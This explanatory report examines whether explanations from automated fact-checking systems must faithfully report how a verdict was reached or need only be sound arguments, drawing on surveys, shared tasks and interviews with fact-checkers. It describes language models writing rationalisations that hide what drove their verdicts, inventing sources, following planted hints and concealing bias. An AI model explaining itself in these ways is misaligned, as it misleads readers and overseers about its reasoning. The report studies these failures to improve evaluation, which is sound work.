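# Whether fact-checking explanations must be faithful or only sound as arguments

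## What an explanation is for in automated fact-checking

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim is true. The system takes a claim, looks for evidence and gives a verdict, such as supported, refuted or not enough evidence. Many systems also produce an explanation, a text published with the verdict to show why the system gave it. The technical literature mostly calls this text a justification. Researchers have not settled whether it only has to give readers a correct argument from good evidence, or whether it must also report what actually led the system to its verdict, which can be quite different from that argument.

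Automated fact-checking copies a job that journalists do by hand. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) opens with an example from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. In a presidential debate in September 2020, Donald Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had brought back nothing. PolitiFact found a gain of about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic, and a gain of 916,000 under Obama and Biden, counting from the recovery after the Great Recession. It rated the claim false. A check like this can take a professional several hours or days, which is the main argument for automating it.

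### From a claim to a verdict

In 2014 Vlachos and Riedel proposed that computer scientists treat fact-checking as a sequence of separate tasks. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) still presents this sequence as the framework that guides research.

The system or a person first picks a claim to check. One common criterion is whether the general public would want to know if the claim is true, as with "Over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" but not "water is wet". A stricter criterion is whether readily available evidence could show if the claim is true, which excludes claims such as "I woke up at 7 am today".

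The next step is evidence retrieval, which searches the web, an encyclopedia or a set of official tables. Most systems treat their source as trustworthy and count a claim as true when it agrees with that source. For this reason, Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false". In the verdict prediction step that follows, a model reads the claim and the evidence and chooses a label. Some datasets offer two labels, while others copy the rating scales of fact-checking organisations and have as many as 27.

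*ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a typical recent system. A language model analyses the claim, writes search queries, collects articles, summarises what they contain about the claim, and searches again if necessary. A final step produces the verdict and the explanation together. Users can download a report that covers every stage.

### Where the explanation comes from

Nothing in this sequence guarantees that the explanation describes how the system reached its verdict. In many systems, one component picks the verdict and another writes the explanation. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, which the organisers supplied as the baseline for a 2026 shared task (a competition in which research teams run their systems on the same data). The system checks claims that combine text and images. One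 part writes questions about the claim, another answers them, a verifier picks the verdict from the answers, and a generator writes an explanation of that verdict from the same questions and answers. All four parts use the same language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the generator works from the evidence and the verdict, so it can write a good case for the verdict regardless of how the verifier used the evidence.

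A single language model can also produce both the verdict and the explanation, in either order. If it gives the verdict first, the explanation cannot have influenced it. Asking for the explanation first could avoid this problem, but it does not reliably improve accuracy. In *Reasoning or Rationalization* (2026), three models checked the same set of claims both ways. Llama 3.1 did better when it explained first (72.5% correct against 69.7%), Qwen3 did slightly worse (88.0% against 89.5%), and LLaDA, which fills in a whole text over repeated passes instead of writing word by word, improved from 86.2% to 89.0%. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports a significant effect of order for GPT-4 on three of five datasets, mostly in favour of giving the label first, and no significant effect for Gemini 1.5. Even when asked to explain first, a model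 may settle on a verdict before it finishes the explanation. LLaDA fixed its verdict within the first few passes under both instructions, well before the explanation was complete.

Ordinary program code can also change a verdict after the explanation has been written. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) presents a system in which a judge model returns a verdict and an explanation in one reply, which a set of fixed rules then checks. If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced" and the judge has decided for or against it, a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish who made the statement, what it was and when. When a verdict fails a rule, the program replaces it with "not enough information", but the judge wrote the explanation to support the original verdict.

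The jobs claim shows how an explanation can be a sound argument without being faithful. Suppose a system has learned from its training data that claims containing the word "nothing" are usually false. It refutes Trump's claim on that basis, and a second component writes a paragraph with PolitiFact's figures in it. The paragraph is correct, and a reader who follows it will rightly reject the claim, but it doesn't mention that the verdict was based on the word "nothing". This system is invented, but Guo and colleagues report a 2019 finding that models trained on FEVER, a large dataset of claims written from Wikipedia, based their verdicts largely on telltale words in the claims.

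### Two purposes in one survey

The survey by Guo and colleagues has shaped how the field describes its work, and it contains both ideas of what an explanation is for. Its section on explanations begins with journalism, where fact-checkers need to convince readers of their interpretation of the evidence, and simply calling something false often fails to persuade. On this account, an explanation is an argument to the public about the claim.

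Later in the same section, Guo and colleagues treat the explanation as a report about the software. They write that good evidence helps to produce a correct verdict, whereas a good justification "accurately reflects the reasoning of the model", "regardless of the correctness of the verdict". Suppose a system wrongly supports the jobs claim because it found the figure of 700,000 in a campaign press release and looked no further. An explanation that includes this fact would be good by this definition, since it lets the reader see the mistake. It would be worthless as an argument meant to convince the public, or harmful if it persuaded people to accept the wrong verdict.

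Guo and colleagues then name three considerations for judging explanations: readability (how accessible the text is to people), plausibility (how convincing it is), and faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). They take faithfulness from research on interpreting models, while their remarks on convincing readers rest on work about journalism. They do not say whether plausibility or faithfulness should take priority when the two conflict.

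The methods that Guo and colleagues survey show this conflict. Some systems highlight the words of the evidence to which a neural network assigned most weight. Laypeople find these highlights hard to read, and experiments had already shown that some heavily weighted words could be removed from the input without changing the prediction. Other systems derive the verdict from explicit logical rules, and the derivation serves as the explanation. Such an explanation is about as faithful as possible, but the method works only for claims that fit the format of a database, such as "London is a city in the UK". Systems that generate ordinary prose can explain any claim in a readable way, but Guo and colleagues suspect that their explanations are plausible without representing how the system actually made its prediction.

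Guo and colleagues saw the danger in combining the two purposes. They list unfaithful explanations among the open challenges because these can be highly problematic, especially when used to convince users that a model's predictions are valid. They add that faithfulness is hard to evaluate, because human judges and human-written reference texts often fail to separate a faithful explanation from a highly plausible unfaithful one.

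### Explanations without a named user

One way to choose between the purposes would have been to ask who would read the explanations. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), two of whom co-wrote the survey, later looked into this as part of a wider question in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*. They took the 100 most cited papers from the reading list that accompanies the survey and marked the passages, nearly all in the introductions, that said what the work did and why. From these they assembled "narratives", accounts of who would use a system, on whose claims, by what means and to what end. The purpose was usually clear, since 82 of the 100 papers offered their work as a way to limit misinformation, but the users were much harder to identify.

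Producing explanations was part of 6.9% of the narratives. Only 6.25% of those discussed who would use the output, and the users were always professional journalists. That figure appears to rest on one narrative out of sixteen, since the other percentages in the paper fit a total of roughly 230 narratives, and 6.9% of 230 is about sixteen. A paper could also have identified its users in a later section, and selecting papers by citation count favours older work. Even so, the result is striking because these papers meant their explanations to be read.

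The omission matters because different people need different things from the same explanation. Someone who scrolls past the jobs claim wants to know whether it is true, and may need only the employment figures and their source. An editor deciding whether to publish the system's next hundred verdicts without reading them wants to know whether the system used employment figures at all. Authors who had neither person in mind could ask for explanations that were convincing and also revealed the model's reasoning, without noticing that they might have to choose between the two. They also had no one on whom to test the explanations. Schlichtkrull and colleagues recommend naming the users, especially for systems that produce explanations, because people interpret explanations differently depending on their biases and technical competence.

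Some of this has changed. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed professional fact-checkers about the explanations they need, and one requirement was that an explanation trace the model's reasoning path. Both the survey and the analysis of the 100 papers predate the use of large language models for most of the pipeline. The scoring rules of current competitions are a better guide to what researchers now reward.

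### How shared tasks score explanations now

CheckThat! is a long-running series of shared tasks on fact-checking. Its 2026 edition was the first to include writing a complete fact-checking article (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*). Each system receives a claim, the verdict that human fact-checkers reached and the documents they consulted, and must return an article with citations. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a paper from one of the competing teams, lists a conclusion that agrees with the assigned verdict among the expected parts. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes the organisers' baseline, which gives GPT-5-mini the claim, the claimant, the verdict and up to 4,000 characters from each source, and instructs it to write. Systems in this task do not reach the verdict themselves, so their articles cannot report how they reached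 it.

The score is the average of four measures listed on CheckThat! Lab's *Task 3* page. The first is whether the human fact-checker's article entails the generated one. The second and third measure whether the cited documents support the sentences that cite them. The fourth is the share of the supplied documents that the generated article cites correctly. The last three therefore reward grounded explanations, meaning ones that the cited evidence supports, while the first rewards closeness to what a human wrote.

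Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, show how well a system can score under these rules without reasoning about the claim. Their program fills in a template by copying a sentence from near the top of each source, putting "According to" and the website's name in front, and adding an opening and a closing line. A small language model checks whether each source supports the copied sentence, with the same model and prompt as the official scorer, but it writes none of the text. The program came second of eleven teams with 0.484, against 0.546 for the winner and 0.272 for the organisers' baseline. When Galat and Rizoiu let larger language models draft the whole article, the score fell, though they tested this on only 29 and 50 claims. By their account, the comparison with the human article favours text that sounds like a fact-checker "regardless of factual content alignment". They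 accept that the template does not produce the fluent prose journalism needs.

In a failed experiment that bears directly on faithfulness, they added the human reviewer's name to sentences with citations, and their citation scores fell by 0.037 because a source cannot confirm who later reviewed it. The scorer penalizes the date of the check and the verdict for the same reason. Statements about how a check was carried out therefore tend to lower the score when they appear in a cited sentence, even if they are true.

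The competition on image-text claims does ask systems to reach their own verdicts. Cao and colleagues count a verdict as correct only if the evidence behind it also scores above a threshold. They score the explanation separately, using a language model to compare it with one written by a human annotator, and this score does not affect the ranking. The winning team's explanations scored 0.56 and the baseline's 0.13. It is uncertain how much these scores mean. When the organisers tested the same general method on evidence, the automatic scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.31 to 0.36, while human raters correlated with one another at 0.50 to 0.58. They did not report a similar test for explanations.

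Another CheckThat! task, on claims about numbers and dates, deals more directly with the model's reasoning. Each training claim comes with 20 reasoning traces, step-by-step texts that GPT-4o mini generated while reaching a verdict, and systems must rank them. A trace counts as relevant if it leads to the correct verdict. This criterion measures usefulness, so a trace can meet it even if the model's verdict didn't depend on the steps it describes.

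So none of these scores measures faithfulness. The organisers may not have decided that faithfulness is unimportant, since they have thousands of human-written articles to compare explanations against and no comparable record of what drove a model's verdict. But Guo and colleagues had warned that comparison with this kind of reference could not separate faithful explanations from plausible ones, and a team that tried to make its explanations more faithful would gain nothing for it on these leaderboards.

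On the sound-argument view, an explanation need only be a sound argument for the verdict. Its premises must be true and sourced, and it must not omit available evidence that would change the verdict. On the faithfulness view, the explanation must also accurately describe what led the system to the verdict.

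## Plausible, sound and faithful explanations told apart

The two views require different properties in an explanation, and researchers do not name those properties consistently. Most of the recent definitions go back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language-processing systems in general. Guo and colleagues take from it their distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which describe the model accurately. This distinction leaves out soundness, which the sound-argument view requires.

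### Convincing people and describing the model

Jacovi and Goldberg's first example is again a system with a separate component for writing explanations. This component is trained on human-written explanations, so its training rewards text that resembles human writing, whether or not the text reflects the basis for the model's decision.

Asking readers whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Even an explanation that helps people make better decisions may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better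 at their task, although the highlighted words played no part in producing the answers.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, define a plausible explanation slightly differently, as one that is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. They note that several explanations of the same answer can be plausible, and that people may react to them differently. They add that a plausible explanation can be factually wrong, since a language model can imitate the structure of good reasoning without getting the facts right. On either definition, a false explanation can be plausible, because plausibility depends on how people respond to the text.

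### What soundness requires

An explanation's soundness depends on its premises, how well they support the verdict and what evidence it omits, not on whether anyone finds it convincing.

In an invented example, a city councillor claims that unemployment in the city halved between 2015 and 2020. The official rate was 8.0% in 2015 and 5.2% in 2020, a fall of 35%, so the correct verdict is "refuted". An explanation that gives these figures and their source is sound but dull, and a reader who distrusts the statistics office may not accept it. A livelier explanation, with a named expert and a story about a factory closure, might persuade more people even if the expert and the story were made up.

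Much of the criticism of plausible explanations therefore does not apply to the sound-argument view. Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, cite research in which users relied too heavily on a model's explanations even when these were incorrect. A defender of the sound-argument view can agree that this is dangerous, because an explanation with false premises is unsound. But they must still answer the criticism that an explanation can be correct in every sentence and give a false picture of how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg's ethical objection to unfaithful explanations is partly of this kind.

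A sound explanation is also not always verifiable. An explanation is verifiable if it gives readers enough to check for themselves that the verdict is correct. With a link to the official table, anyone can confirm the two figures and repeat the division, but they would have to search for more evidence themselves to confirm that nothing important is missing.

### Why omitted evidence matters

In logic, an argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them necessarily. Omitted evidence does not affect soundness, because adding true premises cannot undo a conclusion that already follows. Fact-checks seldom meet this standard. *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) distinguishes deductive from inductive explanation in science, and the same distinction applies to arguments for a verdict. The premises of an inductive argument can all be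 true while its conclusion is false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains.

The unemployment check includes an inductive step before the deductive arithmetic that leads from 8.0% and 5.2% to a fall of 35%. A fact-checker has no direct access to the unemployment rate, so they must infer it from a statistics office's table, assuming that the office counted properly and in the same way in both years.

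Suppose the office had changed its definition of unemployment in 2018 and recalculated the earlier years, putting 2015 at 10.4%. On a consistent definition, the rate would have halved by 2020, from 10.4% to 5.2%, and the councillor would have been right. An explanation that cited the 8.0% originally published for 2015 and the 5.2% for 2020 would still have true, sourced premises about what the office published. It would be unsound only because it left out the revision.

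In 1947 the philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap formulated the requirement of total evidence, which says that anyone applying inductive reasoning to a real situation must base it on all the evidence available to them. Hempel also stressed its importance. Without such a rule, two inductive arguments with true premises can strongly support opposite conclusions, as the original and revised figures do here.

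The requirement still allows a fact-checker to leave out evidence that makes no difference to the support for a conclusion, so an explanation of the unemployment verdict need not mention the city's population or its mayor. The definition of soundness accordingly rules out only omissions that would change the verdict.

"Available" is harder to define, but a workable definition is whatever a competent search could have found when the system gave its verdict. If the word covered only what the system had retrieved, a system could make its explanations count as sound by searching less. Nobody could know that an explanation was sound if the word covered everything that exists, including unpublished records. Under the workable definition, a sound explanation can still support a wrong verdict, for instance if the office published its revision a year later.

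The same condition addresses a problem that Guo and colleagues raise about claims, which is that true statements can mislead. The speaker may have picked favourable data, or the statement may be only technically true, like "I have never lost a game of chess" from someone who has never played. An explanation can mislead in the same ways, and checking each sentence against a source would not reveal it.

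### Four explanations of one verdict

From here on, assume that no revision exists and that "refuted" is the correct verdict. Two systems reach this verdict in different ways. System A compares the official figures. System B has learned that claims by the councillor, Reed, are usually false, and refutes the claim on that basis. System B is realistic, since according to Guo and colleagues, some early systems retrieved no evidence and judged claims only from their wording and from metadata, such as a claim's source.

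System A publishes this explanation: "Official figures put unemployment at 8.0% in 2015 and 5.2% in 2020, a fall of 35%. Halving would have meant 4.0%." The explanation is sound, and it is also faithful because this comparison produced the verdict.

System B could publish the same explanation, which would be just as sound but unfaithful, because the system based its verdict on the councillor's name.

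System B could instead publish: "This claim comes from Councillor Reed, most of whose earlier claims were false." This explanation is faithful but unsound. Even if it describes Reed's record correctly, a speaker's record is weak support for a verdict on a claim that anyone can check against official figures.

Or System B could publish: "A 2021 report by the Regional Labour Institute found that unemployment fell by only about a third, mainly because older workers retired early." Neither the institute nor the report exists. The explanation is unsound because its premise is false, and unfaithful because the verdict did not come from any report. But it is plausible, and might convince more readers than the official figures would, because it also gives a reason for the fall.

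| Explanation | What drove the verdict | Plausible | Sound | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures, from System A | The figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official figures, from System B | The speaker's name | Yes | Yes | No |
| The speaker's record | The speaker's name | To few readers | No | Yes |
| An invented report | The speaker's name | Yes | No | No |

The top two rows contain the same text, so reading it carefully cannot show which explanation is faithful. A reader can judge soundness by comparing the text with the evidence, but judging faithfulness requires comparing it with what the system did. Even a process record that lists the searches run, the sources opened and the sources set aside might not be enough, because System B could have opened the official table and then given it no weight.

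This also means that an explanation can be faithful more or less by luck. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, tested 62 language models and found that explanations imitating human ones were about as faithful as those of models trained to follow instructions. They suggest that some problems may have a single natural solution. A competent model would use that solution, and a model trained to write human-sounding explanations would describe it, whether or not it had access to its own decision process. Similarly, an explanation writer that always cited official figures would be faithful when attached to System A but not to System B.

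A rationalisation is an explanation that a system composes to support a verdict it reached in some other way. System B's paragraph of official figures is a rationalisation, and so is its invented report. The first example shows that a rationalisation can be sound, so on the sound-argument view, calling an explanation a rationalisation is not in itself an objection to it.

### Faithful to the evidence or to the model

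Fact-checking papers also use the word "faithful" in a different sense. *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines faithfulness in a footnote as factual consistency between the explanation and the given evidence. In this report's terms, such explanations are grounded.

One example is a claim that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy wrote a list of jokes about a nation "founded by geniuses but run by idiots". According to the evidence, web forums credited someone named Fritz Edmunds. An explanation that said they credited Elon Musk would contain an error, since his name appears nowhere in the evidence. Human annotators checked 20 explanations from each of several methods for this type of error and eight others. When GPT-3.5 wrote explanations directly from the claim and evidence, 20% had no errors. When several copies of the model debated the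 errors before revising the text, 30% had none, a difference of two explanations. The annotators did not examine what had driven a verdict in either case.

*Read it Twice* (2023), another fact-checking paper, uses "faithful" in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. It calls evidence faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning of the verifier, the part of the system that picks the verdict. If removing a passage makes the verifier much less confident, the passage influenced the verdict. Because both papers use the word "faithful", someone comparing them could easily conclude, wrongly, that they measure progress on the same problem.

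In *RW-Post* (2025), three annotators scored explanations of 40 social media posts for unsupported reasoning, misuse of evidence and whether the verdict was well supported. The paper describes good scores as high faithfulness. The dataset's reference explanations scored between 0.94 and 1.00 out of 1. An explanation could score this well without describing any system's decision, because the annotators only had to compare the text with the evidence.

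*Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis by Serafeimidi (2025), shows how much the two meanings can differ. She gave two language models claims with evidence and asked for a verdict and an explanation, using eight different styles of instruction. In some runs she also told the model that the claim was considered false when it wasn't. With six of the eight styles, GPT-4o-mini returned the wrong verdict "false" on 47% to 73% of claims about numbers, and the smaller LLaMA 3.1 did so on 38% to 68%. Some of these verdicts would have been wrong anyway, since GPT-4o-mini was right on only 55% to 69% of claims without the hint. But with most styles, the hint changed the explanations' "faithfulness" score, which measured how well they matched the evidence, by no more than 0.1 on a five-point scale, and the score stayed around 4.3 to 4.5.

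These scores may be unreliable even as measures of grounding, because a language model assigned them using a method called G-Eval. When Kim and colleagues used G-Eval, explanations in which people found many errors scored close to the maximum of five, and the correlation between the scores and human judgements was at most 0.15. Serafeimidi's explanations may therefore have been less well grounded than their scores suggest.

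Grounding does not guarantee soundness either. In the version of the example with revised statistics, an explanation that cites the old figures is fully grounded in the table it links to, but the verdict it supports is wrong. An explanation that names Councillor Reed as the reason for the verdict may be faithful even if it cites no evidence.

### Describing the decision and causing it

Even among researchers who mean faithfulness to the model, some ask whether the explanation describes how the model reached its verdict, while others ask whether the verdict causally depends on the explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other, so the first should be called explanatory faithfulness and the second causal faithfulness.

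An explanation can be causally faithful only if the model writes it before the answer, though this order does not guarantee faithfulness. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) denotes this order by *ε* ⊕ *y*, where *ε* is the explanation and *y* is the answer, and the reverse order by *y* ⊕ *ε*.

Research methods reflect this difference. Agarwal and colleagues describe two kinds of test. One changes the input, for instance by swapping the order of the possible answers, and checks whether the explanation accounts for the effect, which bears on explanatory faithfulness. The other changes the explanation, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and checks whether the answer changes, which tests causal faithfulness.

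Imagine that System B is redesigned to explain first. It looks up Councillor Reed's record, therefore searches only for evidence against the claim, writes its paragraph of official figures, and derives the verdict from that paragraph. Changing 5.2% to 4.0% in the paragraph would change the verdict to "supported". The explanation is causally faithful, but it omits the fact that the councillor's name determined which evidence the system looked for. The omission did no harm here, but it might hide a one-sided search when the system checks another claim.

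The reverse happens when a simple program inspects a system after the verdict and correctly reports that the speaker's name had the greatest weight. The report is accurate, but the verdict cannot depend on it because the verdict came first. The faithfulness view, as defined here, requires explanations to be accurate about what drove the verdict, which is explanatory faithfulness. Making the verdict depend on the text may be a good way to achieve this accuracy, but the view does not require it.

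*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas in four conditions for the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before they answer. Each step must be causally relevant, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning. The reasoning must be complete, disclosing all the critical causes. It should also be procedurally sound, following the appropriate standards of correct reasoning, such as logic or the law.

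The last condition, logical correctness, is a strange one to include. Barez and colleagues write that it is not strictly necessary, because the model can reason incorrectly, but they then describe the four conditions as jointly necessary. The unemployment example supports their first statement. If System B based its verdict on the speaker's name, a faithful explanation has to describe that bad reasoning. Requiring the explanation to be logically correct would rule out the explanations that reveal a faulty system.

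### Measuring degrees of faithfulness

Faithfulness is usually a matter of degree, although the example so far has treated it as all or nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation only approximates the model's reasoning and so loses some information. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. They propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, and suggest that the answer may vary between models, tasks and even individual inputs. For example, a fact-checking system's explanations might be quite faithful for claims about statistics but mostly rationalisations for claims about politicians' characters.

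Barez and colleagues likewise do not require an explanation to mention every internal computation. It has to identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how they were related.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) quantify this idea in *Walk the Talk?*. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else unchanged, it still preferred the woman 70% of the time, although she now had the other candidate's age and skills. Its explanations cited skills, character and age but never gender, which implied, without stating it, that gender did not matter.

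To measure this, Matton and colleagues divide the input into concepts, such as age or gender, and give each concept two scores:

- **Causal effect.** Change the concept, keep everything else the same, and measure how far the model's distribution of answers moves. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the alternative values of the concept.
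- **Explanation-implied effect.** Take the model's explanations for the original input and for the changed versions, and measure how often they imply that the concept influenced the answer.

The faithfulness of the explanations for that input is the correlation between the two sets of scores. It is high when the explanations mention the influential concepts and leave out the others. Mentioning every concept does not raise it, because the explanations then don't distinguish the influential concepts from the rest.

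A simplified version works for the unemployment claim, using three concepts: the official figures, the speaker's name, and the radio programme on which the councillor spoke. Each concept has an effect of 1 if changing it would change the verdict, and 0 otherwise. System A's effects are 1, 0 and 0. An explanation that cites only the figures implies the same values, so its correlation with System A's effects is 1. System B's effects are 0, 1 and 0, so the same explanation has a correlation of −0.5. The correlation would rise to 1 if System B named the speaker as its reason. Three concepts are too few for a reliable statistic, a problem Matton and colleagues deal with by pooling information across many questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that every test of faithfulness is indirect, because nobody can observe a model's decision process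 directly.

### When the figures and the name both contributed

The definitions are hardest to apply when a system uses both good evidence and something else. Suppose the official figures and Councillor Reed's name both contributed to the verdict, but the published explanation cites only the figures. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on how the two influences combined.

The name may have only slightly increased the system's confidence. In that case, the system would have refuted the same claim from any other speaker, and it would have supported the claim if the figures had shown a halving. If the figures have an effect of 1 and the name an effect of 0.05, the correlation is above 0.99. The explanation is slightly incomplete, but people could still use it to predict the system's behaviour well.

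Or the system may have needed both the figures and the speaker's name to reach its verdict. Perhaps it treats a single pair of figures as too little to refute a claim, and would have answered "not enough evidence" if someone else had been speaking. The figures and the name then have equal effects, and the correlation drops to 0.5. The explanation omits the name even though the verdict depended on it, so another councillor could make the same claim and get a different verdict. If the explanation also mentioned the name, the correlation would return to 1.

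Either influence may also have been enough on its own. The system would then still have refuted the claim because of the figures if the speaker had been different, and because of the name if the rate had fallen to 4.0%. A test that changes one thing at a time would show no effect from either, and the correlation would be undefined. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their tests under the name "redundant justifications". To detect the name's influence here, one would have to change the figures and the name together.

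*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that researchers are too quick to call an explanation unfaithful when it only leaves something out. An explanation in ordinary language compresses the model's reasoning and cannot include every influence. The paper suggests that an explanation is detailed enough in practice if an observer could use it to reproduce the model's answer. This test is reasonable when the name had only a slight effect. But the explanation citing the figures would pass in all three cases, because an observer who read it would predict "refuted" each time. The test covers only the original claim, while the cases differ in how the system would have judged a slightly different one.

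The case in which either influence was enough is the most troubling. An explanation that gives the figures as the reason leads readers to expect that the system would have accepted the claim if the rate had really halved, but the system would still have refuted it because of who made it. Under the definition used here, omitting an influence makes an explanation less faithful to the extent that the influence could have changed the verdict, either by itself or once other things had changed. The explanation is equally sound in all three cases, since the figures are correct and sufficient to refute the claim.

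## How human fact-checkers justify their verdicts

Human verdicts can also have causes that the published explanation leaves out. A journalist who has checked Councillor Reed's past claims may suspect that his unemployment claim is false before she looks up any figures, then publish an article that gives only the figures. If readers accept this from journalists, it is not obvious why they should demand more from software. Whether they should depends on how fact-checkers reach and defend their verdicts, and on what supports an article besides its text.

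### Ten interviews with fact-checkers

Warren and colleagues held their interviews in June and July 2024. They advertised on social media, at an international conference of fact-checkers and on two mailing lists. One list belonged to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), a body at the nonprofit Poynter Institute that certifies fact-checking organisations. More than 200 responses were spurious, with broken portfolio links or incoherent answers. Of the 31 people who were genuinely interested, ten took part. These five women and five men had two to twelve years' experience. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations and two were freelance investigative journalists.

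Each interview lasted about an hour. Participants described a claim they had recently checked, how they found and weighed the evidence, how they chose the verdict and how they would explain it. They also described what they would want from an automated tool. Warren and colleagues sorted the transcripts into themes and counted the participants who mentioned each one. Five themes concerned explanations:

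| Theme | Participants (of 10) | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining processes | 9 | An account of how the tool found and checked its evidence |
| Replicability | 9 | Enough detail for someone else to repeat the fact-check |
| Verifiability | 9 | Sources and specific pieces of evidence to check |
| Explaining uncertainty | 8 | Reasons for the tool's doubts as well as a percentage |
| Faithfulness | 3 | No common demand |

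For P3, a fact-checker in Poland, replicability meant telling readers which website to open, which database to use and which page to search for. P5, also in Poland, said that her organisation avoided paid tools for detecting AI-generated media so that readers could run the same tools themselves. P3 also said that a bare confidence percentage from a tool would make him more sceptical. He would rather see the reason for it, for example that confidence was only 70% because a key report's author had often had papers retracted.

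The counts include everyone who raised a subject, whatever their position on it. The interviewers prepared questions about transparency and about whether a general description of an AI system would be useful, but none about whether an explanation must match how a tool actually decides. That may partly explain the low count for faithfulness. The theme also covers more than faithfulness, since one of its example codes, "mirror human processes", is closer to a wish for human-like explanations. The paper's table gives a count of three participants for the theme, but the text names four.

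### Instinct and the published article

Several participants struggled to explain how they reach a verdict. P7, who directs a Polish organisation, spoke of "instinct". P10, a fact-checker in India, said that after almost six years his mind processed misinformation quite quickly. When the interviewers pressed them, participants said they based their decisions on evidence. They may be right, but their difficulty describing how they decide makes their account less reliable. Instinct might only guide where a fact-checker looks for evidence, or it might settle the verdict before the search begins.

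The published article shows little of the research behind it, and participants acknowledged that their explanations left out some steps. P7 said that "research can be chaotic" and that he took care to present the story logically, step by step. P3's organisation begins its articles with a short list of arguments that must lead to the verdict. If they don't, the team goes back to work on the article.

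An article that omits two useless phone calls and a wrong database is not very unfaithful, since they could not have changed the verdict. Leaving out a hunch is more serious if it could have changed the verdict.

### The disagreement about faithfulness

P5, P6 and P8 wanted explanations that were easy to understand and pass on to readers, even if the explanations did not represent how the tool worked. P5, discussing software that detects manipulated video, accepted that "maybe it's not working like that, inside this black box", but she wanted clues that she could show people, such as a one-second clip that reveals a flaw. Readers can judge the clip for themselves. But she also described the clues as the ones "that give you this high chance" of manipulation. If the software had calculated its percentage from something else, the clip might still be good evidence, but it would be wrong to present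 it as the source of the percentage.

P4, an investigative journalist and trainer in the United States, worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology" and said she would have to be pretty confident in it to use it that way. She wanted a tool to tell her, for instance, that it had searched all of someone's posts from the past 12 months and narrowed them down by keyword, which would help her only if the tool had really run that search. She did not want a technical description of the model. One tool she had used linked to a 20-page academic paper about deep learning, which she thought no journalist would understand.

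The two sides may therefore disagree less than they seem to. P5 could do without an account of the model's internal workings, and P4 objected to a false account of the steps it took. An explanation that pointed to checkable evidence and made no false claims about the process might satisfy both. Seven participants also said they needed to know where a system came from, especially what data it was trained on, to judge when to rely on it, and such an explanation would not tell them that.

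Warren and colleagues interviewed ten volunteers, all in English and three of them in Poland, so their findings cannot be generalised to the whole profession. By comparison, 141 organisations in 71 countries answered the survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of Fact Checkers* (2026). The interviews produced no new themes after the eighth, so the list of concerns may be fairly complete for fact-checkers like those interviewed. But the evidence of disagreement over faithfulness comes from only four people, who were speaking about the tools of mid-2024.

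### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science commonly distinguish how someone arrives at an idea from what supports it. The terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" come from Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938), although Richardson notes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society* that the idea is older. In the usual version, the first covers a scientist's actual thinking and the second covers the defence of the result. A chemist might first imagine a molecule's structure in a dream, but other chemists will accept or reject it because of the experiments.

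This separation was not always the normal view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton described methods meant to produce and validate knowledge at the same time, so following the right procedure was itself a reason to believe the result. In the 19th century, more philosophers came to think that scientists establish a hypothesis by testing its consequences. It then became more common to think that an idea's merit does not depend on how anyone arrived at it.

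Some verdicts depend partly on what the fact-checker did. If a fact-checker writes "we found no record of this report", the search is the evidence. Readers need to know where the fact-checker looked, and the argument fails if the search never took place. In such cases, the explanation must describe that part of the process truthfully, even if it only has to be sound as an argument.

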